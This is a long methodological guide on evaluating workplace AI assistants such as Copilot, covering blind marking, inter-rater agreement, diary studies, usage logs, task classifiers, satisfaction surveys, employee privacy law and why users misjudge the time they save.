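The experiment has only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed it so that the model would fail. The 19-point gap shows how much harm AI can do on such a task, but not how often consultants meet one. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, says that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. Ethan Mollick, one of the study's authors, writes in *Sign of the future*, a 2026 post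 on the blog One Useful Thing, that arithmetic and counting letters have become trivial for AI but the frontier is still jagged. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has broadly overtaken human experts on short, well-defined tasks with checkable answers, while people are still more reliable over long tasks. A task that an assistant fails in late 2026 will therefore probably be longer, or depend on something missing from the files.

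Later work also suggests that better models do not automatically lead to better checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which the model had low confidence. Those who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, to complete with one of 13 models or without AI. AI raised marks by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Pay rewarded both speed and quality, and AI raised it by $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing but only $0.34 per minute on tasks that needed several steps in other software. Participants had only a text chatbot, so today's agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

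Merali also found that each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8%. The quality of people's assisted work stayed flat, even though the models' unaided work improved. Merali attributes this to people stopping when the work seems good enough. If so, an employer that repeats a trial with a newer assistant should expect gains in speed more than in quality.

### Marking the work

Before anyone does the tasks, the organisers should write a mark scheme that describes what each mark means and try it on a few practice answers. On the consultants' ten-point scale for analytical thinking, for example, a 3 or 4 meant that the writer had identified some of the problems but analysed them superficially or incorrectly. Sample answers at the top, middle and bottom of the scale help markers apply it consistently.

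Accuracy and presentation need separate scores, because an assistant can improve one while harming the other. In the brand task, the coherence markers did not know the right answer, and they gave higher marks to consultants with GPT-4 whether or not the recommendation was correct. If the researchers had used only that score, they would have concluded that GPT-4 helped with the task, even though it led consultants to the wrong answer more often.

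Markers should also be blind, meaning they do not know who had the assistant. The organisers can remove names, use the same font and file type for every answer, and shuffle the order. They also have to delete any labels that reveal AI use. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, asks staff to add a disclaimer to work produced with AI, and some participants did so during its tests. Markers may still recognise the assistant's style, so the organisers can ask them afterwards to guess which answers involved AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, their opinions of AI may have influenced the marks.

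At least two people should mark each answer, or a good sample of the answers, without seeing each other's marks. The simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of answers on which they agree, can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose two markers each pass 90 of 100 letters and agree on 86 of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that allows for this, is

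(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The markers in this example agreed on only three faulty letters, and each rejected seven that the other had passed. They need a clearer mark scheme and another practice round. In the trial itself, a third person can settle disagreements.

A second marker also makes the trial more precise. If two markers' scores have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for one marker. The trial then needs a fifth fewer participants to detect the same effect, and paying a second marker may well be cheaper than recruiting the extra participants.

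The choice of markers can change the result considerably. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had several sets of markers assess the consultants' answers to the shoe tasks:

| Markers | What they marked | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per answer, 2023 version | All 18 steps | 38% | 42.5% |
| Three per answer, journal version | All 18 steps | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Two per answer, with experience in shoe design | All 18 steps | 35.9% | 38.9% |
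| Four per idea, with experience in shoe design | Creativity of each idea in the first step | 11.7% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | All 18 steps | 17.1% | 19% |

Every set of markers found a gain, so the improvement was probably real. But its size ranged from 12% to over 40%, so an employer should be wary of any single percentage. GPT-4's marks showed a much smaller percentage gain than the human markers' did, mostly because GPT-4 marked more generously. It gave the consultants without AI an average of 7.1 out of 10, while the three human markers gave them 4.4. The gains in points were nearly the same, at 1.2 to 1.3 from GPT-4 and 1.3 to 1.5 from people. Gains in points or standard deviations are therefore safer to compare than percentages.

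AI markers are cheap enough to mark everything, but people need to check them. Cruces and colleagues had human markers re-mark 10% of the answers blind. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) gave its AI marker a seven-item mark scheme and ten essays that people had already marked. It left those ten out when measuring the AI's agreement with human markers, a useful precaution because the AI had already seen their marks.

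### The Department for Business and Trade's diary

The department's pilot of late 2024 used both a diary and set tasks. In November, it asked its 1,000 Copilot licence holders, except the analysts running the evaluation, to fill in a spreadsheet for one week, even if they had not used Copilot. For each use, they recorded the type of task, how long it took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. Of the 312 people who returned a diary, 300 agreed to its use. The department put the response rate at 32%.

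The 300 diaries contained 1,424 uses, or nearly five per person. The most common were transcribing or summarising a meeting (234), writing an email (167) and summarising emails or other messages (153). The analysts removed 13 entries in which people had typed minutes into a box meant for hours or combined several tasks, which left 1,411 for calculating time saved. A form that records time in minutes and flags any entry longer than a full working day would prevent most such mistakes.

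The analysts calculated the time saved on a task by subtracting the time taken with Copilot from the estimated time without it. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time taken as a loss. For example, suppose an official spends an hour with Copilot on an analysis that would have taken three hours by hand. The saving is two hours if the official needed the analysis anyway, but if nobody would have done it without Copilot, the result is a loss of one hour.

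| Task | Hours saved, uncorrected | After correction for unused output | After correction for unused output and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Meeting summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
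| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The saving on data analysis falls from 2 hours to 0.6, mainly because many of the analyses would not otherwise have happened. The saving on drafting hardly changes, because people mostly drafted documents they had to write anyway. The corrections cut the average saving, weighted by the number of uses, from just over an hour per use to less than half an hour.

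Any diary study should make these corrections, but they are rough. Counting an extra task as a pure loss treats it as worthless, but an analysis that nobody had time for before may be valuable. The correction for unused output may also overstate the time lost. If someone spent ten minutes on a failed attempt with Copilot and then two hours doing the job by hand, they may have recorded 130 minutes, all of which the correction would count as lost. A diary can avoid this by asking separately how long people spent with the assistant and how long they spent finishing the job.

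### The observed sessions

To check the diaries, two researchers watched over video calls as people did set tasks in February and March 2025. They contacted 16 people, hoping for 12, and 11 took part. Three Copilot users and three non-users analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. The other three users and two non-users compared two reports and then wrote a short email about them to senior staff.

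Participants shared their screens and thought aloud. The researchers timed the recordings. A researcher who did not know which group had produced the work scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for quality, meaning format, tone and presentation.

| Task | Time, Copilot / no Copilot | Accuracy, Copilot / no Copilot | Quality, Copilot / no Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
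| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate in Excel, but they summarised the reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. They made the slide faster but much less accurately, so that task would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only time.

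These results cannot show how large the differences are, or even whether they are real. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three Copilot users had been slower than all three non-users, chance alone would separate the groups this completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With groups of three and two, it would do so one time in five. By the formula for the smallest detectable effect, two groups of three can reliably detect only differences of at least 2.3 standard deviations, far more than most trials of assistants find.

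The three Copilot users cannot have averaged 1.5 if they were all marked in whole points, so either the marker gave half marks or one user's work is missing from the scores. If that person failed to finish, leaving them out could make the Copilot average too high.

The participants were not typical either. The non-users were colleagues whom Copilot users had named. For the Excel task, the department chose users who worked in analysis, finance or delivery so that inexperience would not distort the result, but the task therefore gives no information about novices. The department also left out people with health conditions that affected their daily work, although neurodiverse staff were among the most satisfied users of Copilot.

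The department rightly says that the sessions only supplement the diaries. But the sessions do not support the suggestion in its conclusion that the two showed similar trends, and that biased reporting therefore had little effect on the time savings in the diaries. Diary users reported saving 0.6 hours on data analysis, while observed users took more than four minutes longer. For presentations, diary users reported no saving, while observed users saved nearly eight minutes.

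The Excel result fits other evidence from the time. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) reports that leading models tested in 2025 coped with simple spreadsheet tasks but often gave plausible wrong answers on complex ones. The Excel result is weak evidence about the Copilot on sale in late 2026.

A few observed sessions are most useful for showing how people go wrong, such as whether they notice a false total or give up after one bad answer. They also reveal unclear instructions before a larger test. To measure the assistant's effect, an organisation could then give the same tasks to about 60 people with the assistant and 60 without, which would usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation. A web form can record the times and collect the work for blind marking, so nobody would need to watch the participants. The tasks could include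 meeting summaries, the most common use in the diaries. The department left these out because it could not test them in a live session, but participants could work from a recording of a staged meeting.

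## Logging what users do

Set tasks measure what people can do with an assistant when asked to use it. To learn how often people use the assistant in their normal work, and for what, organisers need *usage logs*, the software's automatic records of who did what and when. Logs can cover every licence holder and do not depend on anyone's memory. The software may not record everything an evaluation needs, so organisers should list the fields they want before the trial and ask the supplier which it can provide.

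### What to record

| Field, for each interaction | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| A code in place of the user's name | Do people come back, or do a few enthusiasts account for most of the use? |
| Expertise group | Do novices and experts use the assistant differently? |
| Date and time | When did use settle down, and how long did people spend? |
| Application, such as Outlook or the chat window | Which features do people use? |
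| Model version | Did anything change after an update? |
| Kind of task | What do people use the assistant for, and do the set tasks resemble it? |
| Whether the user copied, edited or discarded the output | Did the output go into anyone's work? |
| Sources retrieved | Did the assistant find the right files? |

For example, a log entry might record that user 0417, a novice, asked for a reply to a complaint in Outlook at 10:42 on 14 October. It might also record that the assistant consulted two policy documents, and that the user inserted the draft and changed a third of it. If the draft cites a repealed rule, the list of documents helps to show whether the assistant took the rule from an old policy, which the organisation can delete, or made it up.

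Logs of what users do with the output are useful but easy to misread. Someone who reads a meeting summary and closes it may have got everything they needed, yet the log will show the summary as discarded. Someone who copies a paragraph into a report will appear to have used it, even if they delete it an hour later. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how bad a draft was, since correcting one wrong figure can matter more than rewriting a page.

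Organisers also need the full list of licence holders, with the date each person got access. People who never open the assistant don't appear in the log, so any average calculated from the log alone will exclude them.

### Counting users

An *active user* is someone who has used the assistant at least a set number of times in a set period. The *adoption rate* is the number of active users divided by the number of licence holders. *Retention* is the share of people active in one period, such as the first month, who are still active in a later one. *Depth of use* is how much active users do with the assistant, for example how many days a week they open it or how many kinds of task they use it for.

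The period in the definition can change the headline enormously:

| Trial of Copilot | Who counted as a user | Share of licence holders |
|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government, late 2024 | Anyone with one interaction in the past 30 days | About 80% |
| Department for Business and Trade, late 2024 | Anyone who used it that week | 64% |
| The same department | Anyone who used it that working day | 30% |
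| Microsoft's 66 firms, 2023–24 | Anyone who used it at least once in the trial | Over 90% |
| The same firms | Anyone who used it that week, in the last two months | About 37% |
| The same firms | Only people who used it every week | 1.6% |

The three British figures could all describe the same people. Suppose that out of 100 licence holders, 20 use the assistant every working day, 30 use it one day a week, 30 use it one day a month and 20 never use it. Monthly adoption is 80%. In a typical week, the 20 daily users, the 30 weekly users and about seven of the monthly users open the assistant, so weekly adoption is 57%. On a typical day, adoption is 27%.

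Measuring active use over 30 days also hides people who give up. Under the Government Digital Service's definition, someone who tried Copilot once on 31 October still counted as active at the end of November. The overall rate of active use reached 83% in October and then held at around 80%, while use in Outlook fell by 10% from its peak and use in Word by 5%. Retention figures would have shown whether the same people kept using Copilot or new users replaced those who stopped.

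Missing records make the figure even less certain. Departments supplied usage data for only 14,500 of the 20,000 licence holders. If the 80% covers only those 14,500, the rate for all 20,000 could be anywhere from 58%, if none of the others used Copilot, to 86%, if all of them did.

An employer deciding how many licences to buy should prefer a weekly measure of use, because a licence costs the same whether its holder uses it daily or once a month. It should also publish the whole distribution, including the number of people who never used the assistant. Average depth of use can mislead because a few people often account for most of the use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

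### From timestamps to working time

Software logs record when someone took an action, such as opening an email, but not how long they worked. Analysts estimate working time by grouping actions into sessions. A common rule is that a session ends after 15 minutes without any action.

Suppose an official opens emails at 9:00, 9:06, 9:14, 9:40 and 9:45. If the analyst counts the 26-minute gap as a break, these records make two sessions of 14 and 5 minutes, or 19 minutes in total. If the analyst allows gaps of up to 30 minutes, they make one session of 45 minutes. Analysts should therefore choose the longest gap allowed within a session before the trial, and check whether the result changes when that limit is 5 or 30 minutes.

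Dillon and colleagues used the 15-minute rule for email in Microsoft's experiment, but refined how they timed the end of a session. They stopped counting time when the person closed the email or 15 minutes after the person opened it, whichever came first, so leaving a message on screen over lunch added at most 15 minutes. In Word, they counted typing and other changes to a document. They also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile, partly because the software sometimes makes faulty records.

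The rule fails in several common situations:

- *Reading and thinking.* An official who prints a 40-page report and reads it on the train leaves no record. With the rule for Word, even reading it on screen for an hour without changing anything may count as no time at all.
- *Two things at once.* Someone who answers emails during an hour-long video meeting may log two hours of work, just as METR's programmers could when they ran two tasks at once.
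- *Other software.* Ten of the 66 firms held their video meetings mainly in programs that Microsoft could not track. Dillon and colleagues left them out of the results on meetings, since their empty records did not mean that nobody met.
- *Agents in the background.* By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. An analyst who treated all those timestamps as staff time would credit each researcher with more than four working days per day.

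For agents, the log should record the user's actions separately from the agent's. If an agent works from 10:00 to 12:00, and its user spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the result, the task took 20 minutes of staff time.

In a randomised trial, some timing errors matter less because they affect both groups. If everyone reads a fifth of their documents on paper, the comparison is still fair. It becomes biased when the assistant changes what gets recorded. Workers with Copilot opened about seven fewer emails a week, out of 158, which Dillon and colleagues find unsurprising if Copilot is summarising them. Someone who reads a summary in the chat window may be doing email work that the email timer misses, so some of the time saved in Outlook could have moved there. An organisation that copies the method should therefore also record time spent in the chat window. It can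 also ask 20 people from each group to keep an exact timesheet for two days and compare it with their logs.

### Sorting conversations by task

A trial with a few hundred participants can produce tens of thousands of requests, too many for anyone to read, but a language model can sort them. Counts and colleagues did this in their May 2026 study, using samples totalling about 5.5 million sessions in Copilot's chat window.

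The researchers first had a program propose categories from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They merged these with others from Microsoft's product managers. The categories have two levels, so that editing text, for example, falls under content refinement. The researchers then drew one request at random from each conversation and gave it to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. They included three other requests from the same conversation as context, because a request such as "give me 10 more" means nothing by itself. The model assigned the sampled request a broad category and a narrower one.

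A separate analysis matched 105,000 conversations to the 332 mid-level work activities in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. A classifier labeled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what Copilot did. Conversations matched an average of 1.7 activities on the user's side and 3.3 on Copilot's. When a conversation matched several activities, the researchers split its weight equally among them, so every conversation counted the same.

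Editing documents made up 22% of what users were trying to do, far more than any other activity. Activities varied a lot by occupation. Programming accounted for 20% of requests from software and IT staff but 2% from marketing staff, who used 35% of their requests to improve text. An organisation can use a similar breakdown to choose set tasks and weight their results.

Counts and colleagues also found that the share of requests for information fell from 38% to 33% between June and September 2025, while the share for improving text rose from less than 22% to 28.5%. They suggest that people are using the chat window less as a search engine, but acknowledge that people may have asked for just as much information while other uses grew faster. A trial should publish the number of requests in each category as well as the shares.

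There is little evidence that the classifier sorts requests correctly. The researchers revised its instructions until it did better on one set of labelled ChatGPT conversations without getting worse on another. Their description of the method gives no accuracy figure, and because they checked the second set at each revision, it was no longer an independent test. The classifier may also do worse on office requests than on the public's conversations. For the classification of work activities, Counts and colleagues rely on checks in an earlier paper by Tomlinson and others, which used human raters and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

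Even modest classifier errors can distort the measured share of each request type. Suppose 10% of requests are for summaries. If the classifier recognises 90% of these but also labels 5% of all other requests as summaries, the measured share will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%, about a third too high.

An organisation can check its classifier by having two people label 200 requests without seeing its labels. If the classifier matches the labels they settle on 85% of the time, the confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90%. The sample should include enough requests from each expertise group, because novices may write vaguer requests that are harder to classify, which could create a false difference between the groups. The organisation should use the same version of the classifier for the whole trial.

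Some analyses use a classifier to judge whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It counts a session as successful if there is evidence, such as code that passes its tests, that the user achieved their goal. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject. But if a classifier infers expertise from the transcript, it may rate users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly. Measuring expertise before the trial avoids this problem. Office work also provides less evidence of success than programming does, since documents such as briefings have no tests to pass.

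### Two AI companies study their own staff

AI companies can study their own staff in unusual detail. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and used a program to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

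The transcripts covered the last six months of that period. A classifier rated task difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per transcript. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of use, and planning or designing code rose from 1% to 10%.

These records support the claim that staff were giving Claude harder work. They do not confirm the 50% productivity gain, because Anthropic's sampling shows the mix of tasks but not how much work people did. As rough support for the gain, the company cites a 67% rise in code changes completed per engineer per day when it adopted Claude Code. But that is a before-and-after comparison, and the value of the extra changes is unclear. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and this work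 included useful tools but also "nice-to-haves".

The survey may also have attracted people with strong opinions about Claude. Posts on internal channels brought in 68 responses, and direct messages to 207 people brought in another 64. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees may have exaggerated the benefits because their answers were not anonymous.

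OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

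In its September post, OpenAI described how it had made earlier estimates of this kind. A classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out uncertain cases. This can make the published success rate too high or too low. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI also recorded how often people had to step in. Over the previous six months, they had done so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

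Researchers choose which tasks to give to an agent, and they may get better at choosing tasks it can do. A rising success rate may therefore reflect this as well as improvements in the agent. The success rate also doesn't measure time saved, since failed attempts take time and nobody did the same tasks without an agent.

### Why heavy use is not evidence of value

Counting requests ranks someone who tries five times and then writes the letter by hand above someone who gets a good draft on the first attempt. Better tools can also reduce the number of requests. Between February and August 2025, the number of messages Anthropic's staff sent per Claude Code transcript fell by a third, while the tasks became harder.

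Comparing heavy users with light ones does not isolate the assistant's effect, because people choose how much to use it even when a lottery decides who gets it. For example, workers with many simple cases may close more cases and also have more chances to use the assistant.

Usage figures become even less informative when people have a reason to raise them. Amazon had an internal leaderboard called Kirorank that scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's programming platform, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) described reports of Amazon staff running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks. Some employees told the news site 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers said the employee was not using AI enough.

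Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, officially because it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that in October a senior Amazon engineer told colleagues in a memo that counting tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes, which suppliers usually charge for) was a "deeply flawed" way to measure productivity. The engineer also argued that token counts still correlate well with output, and encouraged managers to look at the people who use AI most and least. The memo asked engineers who find AI unhelpful to document the reasons.

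Interviewing people who stop using the assistant is useful in any trial, because they know things about it that its enthusiasts do not. The organisers can use the log to identify these people, but they should promise that usage will not affect anyone's appraisal and should not publish rankings of people or teams. Otherwise staff may open the assistant just to be counted, and the adoption rate will no longer show whether they find it useful.

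### Dashboards, surveys and privacy

Many organisations get their usage figures from the supplier's dashboard, which may show only totals. In the cross-government trial, departments took their figures from Microsoft's dashboard and sent them to the Government Digital Service on a form. With only a monthly total, an analyst cannot calculate a weekly rate, measure retention, separate novices from experts or check whether survey respondents were typical. An organisation should therefore ask for records for each user, with names replaced by codes, before it signs the contract. If the supplier refuses, the IT department may be able to set up each expertise group as a separate unit on the dashboard and get a total for each.

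Linking logs to surveys is worth the trouble. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day, 43% said several times a week, and only 2% had not used it at all. But the dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the past 30 days. The 7,115 respondents probably used Copilot more than other licence holders, but evaluators can't tell how much more without linking the two sources. They can do this by including in each person's survey invitation the code that identifies that person in the logs. Someone outside both the evaluation team and the participants' line management should keep the list that matches codes to names, and destroy it on a fixed date.

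Replacing names with codes does not make people anonymous if other fields in the log identify them. For example, a department may have only one pensions expert in a particular office. Counts and colleagues published only totals that covered at least five users from each of at least five customers, and no human could read the conversations. People running a small trial can apply the same minimum of five people to anything they publish or show to managers.

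The text of the requests is the most sensitive part of a log. Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Copilot's chat use is personal, and even a work request may contain a colleague's sickness record. The safest approach is to have the classifier label each request inside a secure system, export only the labels, and delete the text after the accuracy check.

Organisers should explain all of this to everyone before the draw for licences, because they need the comparison group's email and meeting records as much as the licensed group's. Some people will accept a licence but refuse logging. Organisers should keep them in their assigned group and report how many there are. Microsoft left the 66 firms to obtain whatever consent they each needed.

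Agreeing to join a trial is different from consent in data protection law. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, logs that replace names with codes are still personal data for an employer that can match the codes to names, so it needs a legal basis for collecting them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, advises that consent is rarely suitable because employees may not feel free to refuse. Employers usually rely on their legitimate interests instead, and public bodies on their public duties. They must tell staff what they collect and why, collect no more than they need, and assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. An employer that gathers logs to evaluate an assistant cannot simply reuse them to discipline someone for working slowly.

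Rules on monitoring employees vary by jurisdiction. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a company may need its agreement before the trial starts. New York State requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new staff written notice. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. An organisation running one trial in several countries should take legal advice in each before deciding which fields to log.

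## Asking users about satisfaction and time saved

Usage logs record that someone opened a meeting summary, but not whether it helped. The simplest way to find out is to ask users. A questionnaire can reach every licence holder in a day, and users know best whether they like the assistant or find it tiring. Most questionnaires also ask how much time the assistant saves, but users know much less about that because it depends on how long the work would have taken without the assistant.

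### The usual measures

Most trials ask one question about satisfaction, with a five-point scale or marks out of 10. Many also ask how likely people are to recommend the assistant to a colleague, from 0 to 10, and turn the answers into a *Net Promoter Score*, a measure that companies use for customer loyalty. People who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, and people who answer 0 to 6 count as detractors. Then

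Net Promoter Score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors,

which can run from −100 to +100. If 150 of 300 respondents are promoters and 60 are detractors, the score is 50 − 20 = +30, with a confidence interval of about +21 to +39. The 90 people who answered 7 or 8 count only towards the total.

Participants in the UK's cross-government trial rated their satisfaction with Copilot 7.7 out of 10 on average and their likelihood of recommending it 8.2, according to the Government Digital Service. These are good marks, but you can't convert an average into a Net Promoter Score. If 80 people out of 100 answer 8 and 20 answer 9, the average is 8.2 and the score is +20. If 90 people answer 9 and ten answer 1, the average is still 8.2 but the score is +80. It is best to publish how many people gave each answer.

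Usability and workload have standard scales. The *System Usability Scale* has ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The analyst subtracts 1 from each rating of a favourable statement, subtracts each rating of an unfavourable statement from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5. This gives a score from 0 to 100, and the average product gets about 68. The *NASA Task Load Index* measures how hard a task feels. People rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

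*VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both scales from a ten-week pilot at Amazon of an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs faults on employees' computers. The agent scored 86.2 for usability, which is excellent, and 2.5 out of 7 for workload, where lower is easier. However, only 23 of the 100 participants completed the questionnaire, and scores on a standard scale are comparable between products only if similar people answer. If the other 77 would have given the agent 68 for usability, the average for products, its score among all participants would have been 72.

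### Satisfied users may save little time

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,898 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite estimating that they saved half an hour a week or less. More than 100 thought they saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

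The researchers also interviewed 11 staff, who gave reasons for liking the assistant that had little to do with saving time. Several no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search websites for help, and one compared the assistant to a co-worker. They also wanted any measure of productivity to include long-term effects, such as whether engineers keep their technical expertise and still feel that the work is their own. An employer that asks only about time will miss all of this, but the question is still useful because staff may like an assistant without reporting that it saves them time.

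The answer options may also affect the result. The highest option in the bank's survey was two hours or more a week. The cross-government trial's average of 26 minutes a day adds up to more than that, so the average civil servant would have ticked the bank's top box. The jobs and the assistants were different, but people who are unsure also tend to assume that the middle of a scale is the normal answer. An organisation can check for this by giving a random half of its respondents different options. It could also ask for a number of minutes instead.

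Asking users the same questions before and at the end of a trial shows whether the assistant met their expectations. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) followed 175 employees of North Carolina's transport department through an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Employees rated 16 statements from 1 to 5 before their training and again in the last week, with four statements each on usefulness, ease of use, trust and intention to use Copilot. The average for usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62, about a third of a standard deviation, while the other three averages barely changed.

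The most likely explanation is that people had expected too much, since 81% of them had little or no experience of Copilot beforehand. About three-quarters expected to use it for data and charts, but eight weeks later fewer than half said they had. About nine in ten expected to use it for summaries, and about as many said they had. If the department had asked only at the end, a score of 3.62 on a scale with a midpoint of 3 would have looked simply like approval. But the first questionnaire asked about expectations and the second about experience, so their questions were not identical, and no comparison group answered them.

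The researchers used the 133 people who completed both questionnaires and removed nine who had given the same answer to all 16 statements in either one. Those nine may not have read the questions, but someone who honestly agrees with everything would answer the same way, so it is sensible to report results with and without them. Answers to the four usefulness statements agreed so closely that a single statement would have had a reliability of about 0.8. Most trials could therefore ask one or two and use the space for other questions.

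### Reworking the 26 minutes

Respondents to the cross-government survey chose the average time they saved each day from bands ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service counted each answer as the middle of its band, except "more than an hour", which it counted as 60 minutes. The average across the 7,115 respondents was 26 minutes a day.

The cap of 60 minutes pulls the average down, because someone who saves two hours counts as saving one. Counting each band at its midpoint may push it up. A band of 15 to 30 minutes counts as 22.5, whereas the Department for Work and Pensions counted such a band as 15 in its own trial. The wording also matters, because the question asked for time saved per day and 43% of respondents used Copilot several times a week rather than several times a day. Someone who saves half an hour only on Mondays and Thursdays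 should answer 12 minutes a day, but may well tick the band for half an hour.

These are small matters compared with the 12,885 licence holders who did not answer. The average saving per licence depends on what one assumes about them:

| Assumption about people who did not answer | Average saving per licence, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| They saved as much as the people who answered | 26 |
| The inactive ones saved nothing, and the rest as much as the people who answered | 21 |
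| The inactive ones saved nothing, and the rest half as much | 15 |
| They all saved nothing | 9 |

The middle rows assume that the dashboard's figure of 20% inactive users applies to all 20,000 licences. The last row is certainly too pessimistic, since many people who use an assistant every day never fill in surveys. The first row is too optimistic, because only 2% of respondents were non-users. The Government Digital Service converted 26 minutes a day into 13 working days a year. If people who did not answer saved no time, the 13 days would fall to about four and a half.

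A saving in this range is believable. In Microsoft's 66-firm experiment, which measured email time from software records, being offered Copilot cut people's email time by 1.3 hours a week, or about 16 minutes a day. But the table relies on respondents' own estimates, and the survey had no comparison group to check them against. The Government Digital Service warns that the savings are self-reported and that it could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

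### Why users misjudge the time they save

To estimate time saved, a user has to remember how long a task took with the assistant, imagine how long it would have taken without it, and subtract the first from the second. An error in the imagined time becomes a larger percentage error in the saving. Suppose a summary took 10 minutes and would have taken 30 by hand. A user who imagines 40 minutes overestimates that time by a third, but overestimates the saving by half, putting it at 30 minutes instead of 20.

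The best evidence on how wrong such estimates can be comes from METR's early-2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, and the programmer would think it would have taken 179 minutes without it. A questionnaire would then record a saving of 36 minutes, although AI had added 23.

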